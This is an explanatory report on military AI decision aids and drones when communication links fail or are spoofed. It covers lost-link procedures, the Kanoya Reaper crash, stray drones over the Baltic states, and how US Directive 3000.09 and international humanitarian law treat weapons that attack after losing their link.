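# Military AI decision aids under lost communications and partial information

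## What are military AI decision aids, and what do they lose when links fail?

A military decision aid, which military writers also call a decision support system, is software that interprets data or recommends actions to a person who then decides. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*, such software dates from the 1970s, and early versions followed rules written by hand. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) give the simple example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same output. Newer aids learn patterns from large amounts of data. They can pick out a tank in a drone's video or pull names and places from intercepted calls, but how they reach an output is often hard to trace.

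The best-known American aid is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence for targeting. The Pentagon made it a formal program of record in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot.

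Decision aids only give advice, but some weapons have more autonomy, and the US military classifies these by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The standard example is a "fire and forget" missile, which needs no further help to home in on the target the crew has chosen. A target group must be a particular group, such as a given column of enemy tanks, rather than a type, such as all tanks of one model.

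An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is still autonomous under the directive if someone is watching and can stop it. One example is the Phalanx gun on US warships, which fires on incoming missiles by itself in its automatic mode. Attack drones are harder to classify. CSIS describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous, but says in the same paper that nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission on its own. The V2U is probably the closest so far.

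### From sensor to commander

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe an imagined case that covers nearly the whole chain. A satellite photographs a site where the enemy has hidden vehicles. Other sensors intercept messages between enemy commanders, and people living nearby post about unusual military movement. The aid matches these reports and fuses them into one picture. It then classifies what they show, attaching a label such as "armoured vehicles, hostile" and a level of confidence. It recommends targets to an analyst in a ranked list, each with its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it.

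The analyst then learns that the vehicles are about to leave and asks again, this time only for forces already in the area. The aid suggests a munition with a larger blast and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. A commander, with a military lawyer available, must weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

In this story every message arrives. In war a link may be slow, or intermittent, working for a few minutes and then dropping out. It may be one-way, like the broadcast that a submerged submarine can receive but not answer. An enemy may falsify what the link carries, or the link may simply be dead. Each failure damages the chain differently:

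| Link | Sensing and fusion | Classification | Recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Positions are old on arrival | The label describes an earlier state of the site | Options include aircraft that have since left | Approval reaches the unit after the target has gone |
| Intermittent | A gap in reports looks like a quiet sector | Fewer images support each label | The list ranks only what got through | The commander may miss a correction to an earlier report |
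| One-way | Nobody can ask the sensor for a second look | A doubtful label stays doubtful | The aid cannot confirm which units are ready | Orders go out with no acknowledgement, or reports go up with no reply |
| Falsified | False objects or positions enter the picture | A phantom gets a confident label | The ranking looks normal | The commander may approve a strike on the wrong object |
| Dead | The picture stops at the last report | Distant sensors add nothing new | The aid works from old data or returns nothing | No superior can approve a strike or call one off |

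The area that must be searched for moving vehicles grows with the square of the delay in reporting their position. If the vehicles can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, a report that is one minute old places them within a circle with a radius of about 0.7 kilometres, which covers 1.4 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the radius is 6.7 kilometres and the area is 140 square kilometres, a hundred times as large. The estimate of civilian harm also becomes outdated, because it describes the people and buildings around a place that the vehicles have left.

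Missing data can also bias an aid's output. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the availability of sensors can bias the data an aid relies on, and jamming changes which sensors are available. If an enemy jams the northern half of a front, most reports will come from the south. An aid that ranks targets by the amount of evidence for them will then move southern targets up the list, although nothing in the south has changed.

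A falsified link is harder to detect than a failed one, and in that respect it is worse. When a link fails, the screen can show the time of the last report, and the crew can allow for the age of the data. Spoofed data arrive on time and in the right format, so the commander receiving them would have little reason to suspect them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list such data among the ways an adversary could make an aid misidentify a target.

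### Where the model runs

How much an aid can still do when a link fails depends partly on where its model runs. Many aids send their data over a network to a model in a data centre, so they get no answer if the connection is lost. Models as large as Anthropic's Claude, which is reportedly part of Maven, need data-centre hardware. An edge model runs on local hardware, in the vehicle or at the command post, so it keeps working without a network. It is usually smaller and therefore somewhat less capable.

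A broken link takes away both computing and information, and an edge model on a drone restores only the computing. The model has the drone's own camera and whatever maps and target lists the crew loaded before take-off. It does not receive, for example, a radio intercept or a villager's message that families have moved into the building next door.

Forces could lose a remote model to jamming or because its supplier switched it off. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) therefore directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which US forces depend.

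Remotely piloted vehicles depend most on the link. CSIS estimates that it takes three to six people for a single first-person-view drone to hit its target, and says most such drones fall or drift off course once they lose contact with their operator. In Ukraine, software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 argues in War on the Rocks that electronic warfare against remotely piloted systems has made AI-enabled weapons a necessity.

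### Four places for a default

People can decide in advance what happens when a link fails, and they can do so in four places. The first is the vehicle, whose control software may tell it to circle, fly home or land. The second is the decision aid. When evidence is thin, it may keep ranking targets or it may abstain, meaning that it gives no recommendation and lists the information it lacks. The third is the operator's orders, including the rules of engagement that govern when a unit may fire, which cover what the crew does if nobody answers. The fourth, which sits above the others, is the state's doctrine on how its forces act when headquarters stops communicating. Directive 3000.09 also treats system design, rules of engagement and doctrine as separate.

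A default set in the aid does not change defaults set elsewhere, such as in the crew's orders. For example, a coastal battery's aid might abstain whenever its radar data are more than a minute old, while the crew's orders allow them to fire on any unidentified ship once headquarters has been silent for an hour. When the aid abstains, the crew lose its advice but keep their authority to fire, so they may end up shooting on worse information than before.

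A restraint default is a rule that the system must not use or recommend force unless stated conditions hold. A design is fail-safe if a failure leads to holding fire, as with a missile that destroys itself when it loses contact. A design is fail-deadly if a failure leads to attack, as with a nuclear force that has standing orders to retaliate if its capital stops transmitting.

American legislators use "fail-safe" more loosely. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". Such mechanisms offer little protection when a distant vehicle loses its link, because manual control needs the link.

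Holding fire can also require action. Suppose a crew launches a missile at what they take for a warship, and a minute later a new report suggests that the target is a ferry. If nobody acts, the missile hits. To prevent that, the crew must send a command that turns the missile into the sea. If the link has failed, the missile's own software must turn it, under a rule that somebody set before launch.

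Similarly, Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to terminate an engagement or obtain further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), also had a clause on lost communications. The directive is not a general rule of restraint, however, and expressly states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

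### The gap in US policy

The main US directive on weapon autonomy does not cover decision aids. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action.

Oddly, the directive covers targeting code built into a weapon but does not apply when a headquarters runs much the same code on its own computers. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing potential targets to an operator and prioritising targets already selected. The directive requires realistic testing of a missile launcher with these functions built in, and it lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure.

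Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that a decision aid has already shaped the choice by the time a person sees it. They therefore call the usual justification for these aids, that a person still decides, a flawed presumption. They also point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Degraded communications strengthen their case, because a commander who has lost the other channels has little left to check the aid against.

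NSPM-11 requires all AI in the national security agencies, including decision aids, to be reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of robustness covers conditions the system was not intended for. The standard is sensible but general, and the memorandum sets no specific test for a severed link.

CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that directs force as well as the munition that delivers it. Its proposed wording still requires that the system engage targets without further human intervention, so an aid that waits for approval might not count, although CSIS also writes that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill should. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions. NSPM-11 ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days of June 5, 2026, or by September 3. By early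 December there was no sign of it in the news.

The Senate committee's June draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. It would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The draft bars AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon but does not ban its use in nuclear targeting.

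The Pentagon is planning for autonomy on a much larger scale. Its office for autonomous warfare started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The command does not exist yet and needs authorisation from Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, made public a November 30 memo that sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for nominating a commander and October 1, 2027 for an initial operational capability.

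## What does a drone do when its control link is lost?

A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board to take over when its control link fails, so its crew load instructions for that case before take-off. The onboard software that follows these instructions, called lost-link logic, controls how the aircraft flies by default. Separate rules determine whether the drone may attack after losing its link.

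### From the first missed command to the ground

The control link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which brings back video and readings such as speed and height. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats the link as lost if either one fails. On the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, the uplink normally carries a continuous stream of commands. If the stream stops for longer than a set time, the flight computer starts the lost-link logic. This delay keeps the aircraft from abandoning its mission over a very short dropout.

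The table shows a typical sequence. Designs differ, and few drones go through every stage.

| Stage | What starts it | What the aircraft does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Commands stop arriving | Starts a timer | The timer is running |
| Waiting | The timer is running | Hovers or carries on with its task | The timer runs out |
| Signal | The link is still down | Changes its radar code to 7400 | Controllers learn its planned route |
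| Route | The timer has run out | Climbs if it is too low, then flies to a planned point | It reaches the point |
| Holding | Arrival at the point | Circles and waits for the link | A time limit passes |
| Ending | The time limit has passed | Flies home and lands, or comes down by parachute | The flight is over |
| Reconnection | The link returns, at any stage | Drops the plan and obeys the crew again | Normal flight resumes |

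The code in the third row comes from the transponder, a radio that answers air traffic radar. Some drones switch to 7400 automatically. Controllers did not always have such a clear signal. *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2012) reports that a lost link often appeared on the radar screen as a radio failure, which can also happen to an aircraft with a pilot on board. The drone's pilot, on the ground, may still be able to telephone the controller and explain.

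### Three designs

*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a set of instructions for the US Army's small Shadow reconnaissance drone, gives the timer as 15 seconds. The Shadow then flies straight to a "holding and ditch point" that the crew chose before launch, and circles there at 2,000 feet or lower. If the link has not returned after an hour, the aircraft stops its engine and opens a parachute. The engine has to stop first because it could damage the parachute. The parachute system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet, so the circling height keeps the Shadow low enough to use it.

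The Shadow is not designed to return home by itself after losing its control link. This is reasonable for a small unarmed drone if it comes down on empty ground. The instructions keep it inside airspace reserved for it.

The Reaper is far more expensive, and its lost-link logic is designed to bring it back. If the aircraft is below a set altitude when the logic starts, it climbs towards a waypoint that usually lies in line with the runway. The climb is meant to get it away from the ground, people and buildings, to where it can try to regain the link. Once it reaches the set altitude at the waypoint, it begins what the Air Force calls its emergency mission, a route loaded in advance.

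Small drones follow a simpler return procedure. The pilot of an X10, made by the American company Skydio, can set how long the drone waits after losing its link (Skydio, 2024). During the wait, the X10 hovers if the pilot was flying it by hand and otherwise continues its automated task. It then flies directly back and lands, unless the pilot has set it to stay and hover. It lands at a home point if the pilot has set one. Otherwise, it returns to the last place where it was tracking someone or something, or to its take-off point if it has tracked nothing.

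Satellite navigation often fails at the same time as the link, because a jammer may target both. The X10 can then use its cameras to work out its position and find its way back, though fog or open water would give the cameras few visible features to navigate by.

### The Reaper at Kanoya

On August 22, 2023, a Reaper returned to Kanoya Air Base in Japan after a mission. The pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too high on its approach, so he landed it manually. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes the next 33 seconds in detail.

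The drone touched down normally, and the pilot pulled the throttle back to idle. Three seconds after touchdown, the uplink failed. The lost-link logic set the engine to full power for a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. Nine seconds later, the drone took off. The uplink returned six seconds after takeoff, and control passed back to the pilot automatically.

The pilot's throttle lever was still at idle, so the aircraft lost speed and stalled within four seconds, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The pilot did not push the throttle forward until 11 seconds after the link returned. He also pulled the nose up steeply, which made the stall worse. The Reaper hit the runway four seconds later, veered off and struck a light box. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft, valued at $21.5 million, was a total loss.

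The board named two causes, the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around procedure. It did not blame the lost-link logic. Reaper crews are supposed to move their throttle to match what the aircraft is doing, or switch off the ground antenna, which keeps the link down so that the aircraft stays on autopilot. This crew had a loud beep, a red warning and a sudden change of camera to alert them. They saw that the aircraft was going around but did not realise that lost-link logic was flying it.

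The equipment was also in poor condition. A cable to the aircraft's upper antenna was close to complete failure, although technicians had replaced it ten days earlier, and the crew had to use an antenna setting that was worse for landing. The fibre-optic connection on the ground was degraded. The crew had had link problems every day of their deployment. The manufacturer, General Atomics, never found out why the uplink came back when it did.

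Even so, the lost-link logic deserves more criticism than the board gave it. Climbing away makes sense for a drone that is still approaching the runway, because it gains height and time. But the logic applied this rule for flying near the ground to the Kanoya Reaper after it had landed and was slowing down. The board found that the crew could have finished the landing safely if the link had held.

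Staying on the runway would also have been risky, since nobody could have steered or braked until the link returned. A better rule would have needed software to do both. The more serious weakness was in reconnection, the last row of the table. The go-around was working until the link returned and the aircraft accepted an idle throttle setting mid-climb. A design that required the pilot to confirm the settings before taking control, or that rejected a command certain to cause a stall, would probably have saved the aircraft. But confirmation takes time, which a pilot trying to avoid another aircraft might not have.

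### What air traffic controllers need

A drone that follows its lost-link plan correctly can still cause trouble if nobody nearby knows the plan. In a student study for the research organisation MITRE, Dean and colleagues found that manufacturers and operators used many different lost-link procedures, so an air traffic controller could not tell where a drone would go. Drones at the time also could not detect and avoid other aircraft, so the controller had to move those aircraft out of the way.

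Thompson and colleagues tested how much time controllers need for this. Ten working controllers from seven US centres each spent three days at an FAA laboratory. They handled simulated high-altitude traffic in a sector near Oakland, California, in 14 scenarios of about half an hour. In one scenario no link failed, and in another the drone lost its link but stayed on its original flight plan. In the other 12, the drone eventually turned onto a new route.

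The researchers varied two delays in these 12 scenarios. The first ran from the 7400 signal until the controller received the drone's new route, and lasted one or four minutes. The second ran from that point until the drone's first turn, and lasted two or four minutes. The controller received the route by radio from the drone's pilot, on a sheet of paper, or on screen, where it was ready to accept.

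How the controller received the route mattered most. Controllers rated overall safety at 9.4 out of 10 when the route appeared automatically on the screen, 8.7 when it came on paper and 7.7 when the pilot read it out. Reading it out tied up a busy frequency. With radio or paper, the controller also had to type in the route, which had seven parts. Entering it took at least two minutes on average, and two minutes was the shorter of the delays before the drone turned, so many drones turned before the controller had finished. Nearly all the entries were complete within seven minutes, but the slowest took more than ten. The automatic method failed once, when a controller did not notice the small marker announcing the new route.

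The study recommends that controllers receive the route within two minutes and that the drone then wait at least another four minutes before turning. The evidence for the two figures is uneven. The researchers never tested a two-minute wait for the route, and elsewhere in the study they accept a wait of up to four minutes. Controllers preferred a one-minute wait to a four-minute one, but some said one minute left them no time to prepare when the pilot was going to read the route aloud.

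The case for four minutes before the turn is stronger, because it rests on how long the typing took. The controllers' ratings were mixed. They reported more work with two minutes, but rated overall safety slightly lower with four. No drone with a lost link came too close to another aircraft in any scenario. However, only ten people took part, which is a small sample, and some said the traffic put less pressure on them than real traffic could. Only one drone lost its link at a time, whereas a jammer could cut off several at once.

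The researchers placed the first turn at a named point on the existing route, which a controller can enter immediately and pass on to neighbouring sectors. They also considered a turn after a fixed number of minutes, but its location would be uncertain and the controller might have to correct the route several times.

### Aircraft that left the plan

All of this assumes that the aircraft follows its instructions. On September 13, 2009, a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan did not respond to its controllers and kept flying towards the border. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, a manned US aircraft brought it down in a remote part of the north, where it hit a mountainside. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* adds that the drone was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and that an F-15E fighter shot it down with a missile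 as a last resort after repeated attempts to regain control failed.

On August 2, 2010, US Navy controllers lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland. The aviation news site FlightGlobal reports that it should have returned to base, but flew more than 30 kilometres the wrong way and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles (64 kilometres) from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy then found a software fault that had let the helicopter depart from its programmed flight.

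Both aircraft kept flying, which gave people time to act. Other drones have disappeared. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) describes an MQ-1 Predator, an older and smaller relative of the Reaper, that lost contact in May 2009 and never returned. Searchers did not find a crash site.

In June 2015, another Predator caught fire after a fuel leak in its engine compartment. U.S. Air Force investigators concluded that the fire damaged the data link, the electrical system and the flight controls before the engine failed completely. The aircraft had a lost-link profile but could no longer fly it. Such a profile has a fair chance of working when the link is jammed, because jamming leaves the rest of the aircraft intact, but damage that cuts the link may also disable the systems needed to fly the profile.

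### Drones that crossed borders

Interference with satellite navigation causes a different failure, in which a drone may keep its instructions and even its control link but lose track of its position. The Associated Press' *Stray Ukrainian drones over Europe as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) explains the two main methods. Jamming drowns out satellite signals with a strong signal on the same frequency, so the receiver cannot calculate its position. Spoofing sends imitation satellite signals that make the receiver calculate a false position.

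A drone's lost-link procedure also depends on knowing its position, because its waypoints, holding point and home are all map locations. If its navigation signals are spoofed, the drone could carry out every step correctly and still arrive in the wrong country.

Drones repeatedly strayed into other countries in 2025 and 2026, as Ukraine attacked Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted nine incidents in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in all of 2025, and at least 15 more by May 21, 2026. Some of these were drones found on the ground. On March 25, one hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant. On May 7, another struck an empty oil tank in Rezekne, nearly 50 kilometres inside Latvia, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). Latvia's defence minister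 and prime minister resigned within a week.

On May 19, a NATO jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. It was the first time NATO's Baltic air patrols had fired a missile in defence of the alliance since the three Baltic countries joined in 2004, Reuters reported in *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026).

The incidents continued into the autumn. One night in November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace, and one of that night's drone warnings covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). On November 27, a drone briefly crossed into Latvia, which sent up an interceptor drone while NATO scrambled jets (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). Latvia's military did not say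 where the drone had come from or whether it had been destroyed.

The best evidence on the cause comes from Finland, where four drones came down in March and April 2026. Finnish police and border guards found that the drones were Ukrainian and not aimed at Finland. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that the investigators blamed strong interference with satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, and the weather.

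Soon after the Auvere drone crashed, Estonia's prime minister linked it to a Ukrainian attack on Russia. Seven months later, prosecutors closed the case because too little of the drone was left to establish its origin, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). They found no reason to think it was an attack on Estonia.

Ukraine says that Russia deliberately steers Ukrainian drones into NATO countries, and its foreign ministry told Reuters that it had intelligence to prove this. A senior Swedish military source said instead that Ukraine deliberately flies drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. Deliberate steering is possible with spoofing, but the public evidence supports only the weaker claim that Russian interference sent drones off course. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung,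 a German political foundation, points out that only a small number of the hundreds of drones Ukraine launched towards north-western Russia strayed. If that proportion stays the same, more launches will mean more incidents.

About 20 Russian drones flew into Poland in September 2025, but the Associated Press does not attribute the border crossing to jamming.

The Finnish cases also show a limit of the Shadow's approach of stopping the engine. That may be the safest ending for an unarmed reconnaissance drone over an empty range, but the drones in Finland carried explosives, and one exploded when it fell. Where a drone falls matters much more when it carries a warhead, and a drone that has lost its position cannot check what is below it.

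### The trouble with a fixed route in war

In peacetime, it helps if as many people as possible know where a drone will go when it loses its link, because controllers can then clear the airspace and the crew know where to look for the aircraft. In war, the enemy can also use this knowledge.

If a small drone flies straight back to its take-off point whenever it loses its link, an enemy can jam it and follow it home to the crew. If it instead circles at the same point for an hour, as the Shadow's instructions require, an enemy who has seen this once can wait there with a gun the next time. The enemy also has a further reason to jam, because jamming lets them choose when the drone begins its route. A drone that transmitted a radar code to signal its lost link would be even easier to target.

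Another danger of using advice written for civil airspace in war is that the drone may fly too far before it turns. Suppose the controller gets the route two minutes after the drone's signal, and the drone turns four minutes later. At 214 knots, the cruising speed of the slower drone in the FAA simulation, it would fly about 40 kilometres straight ahead before turning. Over California, this gives controllers time to move other traffic, but near a front line it could take the drone deep into enemy air defences.

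Crews can reduce these risks by choosing a new route and holding point for each flight, and by setting a home point well away from themselves. The X10's settings allow a separate home point, and the Shadow's crew enter their holding point before every launch. But crews have to give friendly controllers and air defence crews the new route before take-off, because they may have no way to tell them once jamming starts.

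## May a weapon attack on its own after its link is lost?

Directive 3000.09 sets the main rules for US forces on whether a weapon may attack after its link fails, and it bans no type of weapon outright. The weapon may finish an attack on a target that an operator selected beforehand. A weapon that selects its own targets generally needs approval from senior Pentagon officials, but once approved it may keep attacking without a link.

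### The missing sentence

The Department of Defense dealt with lost communications in one sentence of the 2012 edition. That sentence required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that, if the link failed or degraded, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

The 2023 edition has no such sentence. DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme, quoted an official who called the new edition "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, compared the two editions in detail but did not discuss the deletion.

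Much of the rule remains in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which has no exception for a lost link. If a drone takes its targets from an operator but is programmed to choose its own when jammed, it has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The current text is broader than the old sentence in that it also covers weapons on crewed vehicles.

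The old sentence only set a condition for skipping the senior review. A weapon that failed the condition could still go through the review and pass. Neither edition flatly prohibits a weapon from choosing new targets after its link fails.

The change matters because it removed an engineering requirement. The 2012 sentence prohibited specific weapon behavior, whereas the current definition depends on what the designers intend. If a software fault makes a jammed drone switch to a new target, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the switch. A general duty to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" then applies. A tester could check the old rule by cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon attacked anything new. To test compliance with the general duty, somebody must first decide how often such attacks may happen.

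| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition | Effect when the link is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New targets | Explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles | No separate rule, but the definitions still apply | A weapon built to choose new targets generally needs senior approval |
| Time | The weapon must finish within the time its commander and operator intend | Same | The weapon may continue until the time runs out |
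| Area | No limit in the general policy | The weapon must also stay within the intended area and other constraints | The weapon may not chase a target out of the area |
| Outside the limits | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input | The weapon must end the engagement |
| Testing | Must "ensure" that the weapon meets these rules | Must give "sufficient confidence" that it does | Testers may accept some remaining risk |

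The 2023 text is stricter than the 2012 text for a jammed weapon because it replaces "seek" with "obtain". A drone that sends a request over a dead link has sought input, so a lenient reader of the 2012 text might have let it continue. Under the 2023 text it has to stop, because it cannot obtain input until someone answers. The drafters may not have had lost links in mind when they changed the verb.

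These limits come from the commander's intentions, and the directive gives no numbers, so one commander could allow ten minutes over a single crossroads and another twelve hours over a whole strait. A weapon that stays within its limits does not have to stop just because it loses its link.

Human Rights Watch welcomes the limit on area but objects that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure". It also worries that the new 2023 definition of an unintended engagement covers only force against the wrong target and would exclude damage to civilian infrastructure near the right one. That worry seems overstated, since the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

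Both editions let the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in urgent cases. The 2012 edition excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 edition dropped that exclusion, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of every such weapon.

### A missile fired at a chosen vehicle

Suppose an operator selects one armoured vehicle, fires a missile at it, and loses contact with the missile a few seconds later. The missile may still hit the vehicle, because the operator selected the target and neither edition requires the link to last until impact.

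The question is harder if the missile has to find the vehicle again. Some missiles fly to an area and only then switch on the seeker, the sensor that finds the target. The directive still counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected target. The classification therefore depends on what the crew does as well as on the hardware. Even if everyone follows the procedure, the missile may hit the wrong vehicle if the selected one drives off and a similar one takes its place.

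*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where communications do not work, and that nobody can recall after launch. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, argues that people have still exercised judgment, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired. Existing radar-guided missiles work in much the same way, but with a less capable seeker. The argument is persuasive if the missile flies for a minute towards aircraft that the crew has already identified, but the longer the missile searches, the less the crew's judgment at launch covers what it finds.

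### A drone told to attack any vehicle of a type

Now suppose the operator orders a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model within a given valley. The operator has chosen a type of target and an area but no particular tank, so the drone is an autonomous weapon and its makers need senior approval. Losing the link doesn't change this, because the drone was going to select its own targets anyway.

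The 2012 sentence explicitly ruled out avoiding the review by calling the drone semi-autonomous and letting it seek targets by type only when jammed. The definitions in the 2023 edition lead to the same result if whoever classifies the drone admits that seeking targets by type is one of its intended modes.

Horowitz gives a comparable example from the air. In an active war zone, a commander sends out an autonomous aircraft authorized to identify and attack enemy bombers by itself, and the commander remains accountable. But bombers are large and few other things in the sky look like them, whereas a valley may contain burnt-out tanks, captured tanks that friendly troops are driving, and families sheltering next to a working tank. Horowitz accepts that such surroundings matter, and regards an autonomous tank as one of the hardest weapons to build and test.

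### A weapon approved as autonomous

A weapon that has passed the senior review may select and attack targets after its link fails, within its time and area limits. Before development, the reviewers must check that the weapon will stop or obtain input if it cannot keep to those limits. It needs a new review if its makers later change it substantially, for example by giving it new types of target or preparing it for different enemy countermeasures.

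Some autonomous weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as the Phalanx gun does. The 2023 edition extended this exemption to weapons placed away from the base they protect and to weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. The exemption applies only when these weapons target equipment, not people.

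The extension raises a problem. The directive requires that an operator-supervised weapon let its operator step in and stop an engagement even after a failure, and it counts degraded communications as a cause of failure. A sailor can switch off a Phalanx from inside the ship, but someone supervising a gun 20 kilometres away needs a link to do so. If that link fails, the gun is no longer supervised in any useful sense and should arguably stop firing, but no clause in the directive requires it to.

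Outsiders cannot tell how the Pentagon applies the review. In 2019, according to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that by the autumn of 2023 the Pentagon was declining to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could use the details of a weapon's limits. But the Pentagon could publish the number of weapons it has approved without revealing those details.

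### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made it common for a drone to finish an attack after its link fails. The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers it by watching its video. According to CSIS, electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all cut the link. Several of these problems get worse near the target, because hills and trees block the signal as the drone dives and the target may carry a jammer.

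Terminal guidance software takes over for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the video, and the software follows the marked object from frame to frame and steers towards it. If the pilot's video cuts out, the drone keeps going. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to Ukraine, but under the directive's definitions this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because the pilot selected the target.

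The best-known performance figures come from an earlier CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, published in March 2025. She estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a hit would take between one and two drones on average instead of five to ten. The estimates do not come from a controlled trial, and they do not show how much of the gain comes from the last few seconds of flight. But even half the improvement would explain why both armies want the software.

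The software follows a shape in an image, and smoke, branches or a sharp turn can hide that shape. If the drone then breaks off the attack or dives at the target's last known position, it is still carrying out the pilot's choice. If it instead looks for the nearest similar vehicle, it is choosing a target itself, which the 2012 sentence prohibited. The pilot's screen is blank, so the pilot could not tell which of these the drone was doing.

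Nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. A drone that loses its link 500 metres from a target vehicle, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, reaches it in 18 seconds. The pilot was watching for most of the flight, but in those 18 seconds a civilian could walk up to the vehicle or its crew could try to surrender. A drone that loiters for hours without a link poses a much greater risk, because the scene could change completely before it attacks.

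### What the law requires in cases of doubt

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, also restricts attacks according to what the attacker knows. The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt whether they are one. Article 52(3) applies to places that normally serve civilians, such as homes, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military purposes. This presumption would protect an ordinary house that might contain a command post, but it would not protect a tank.

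Article 57 imposes duties before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on the attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods with a view to avoiding or minimising civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, the attack must stop.

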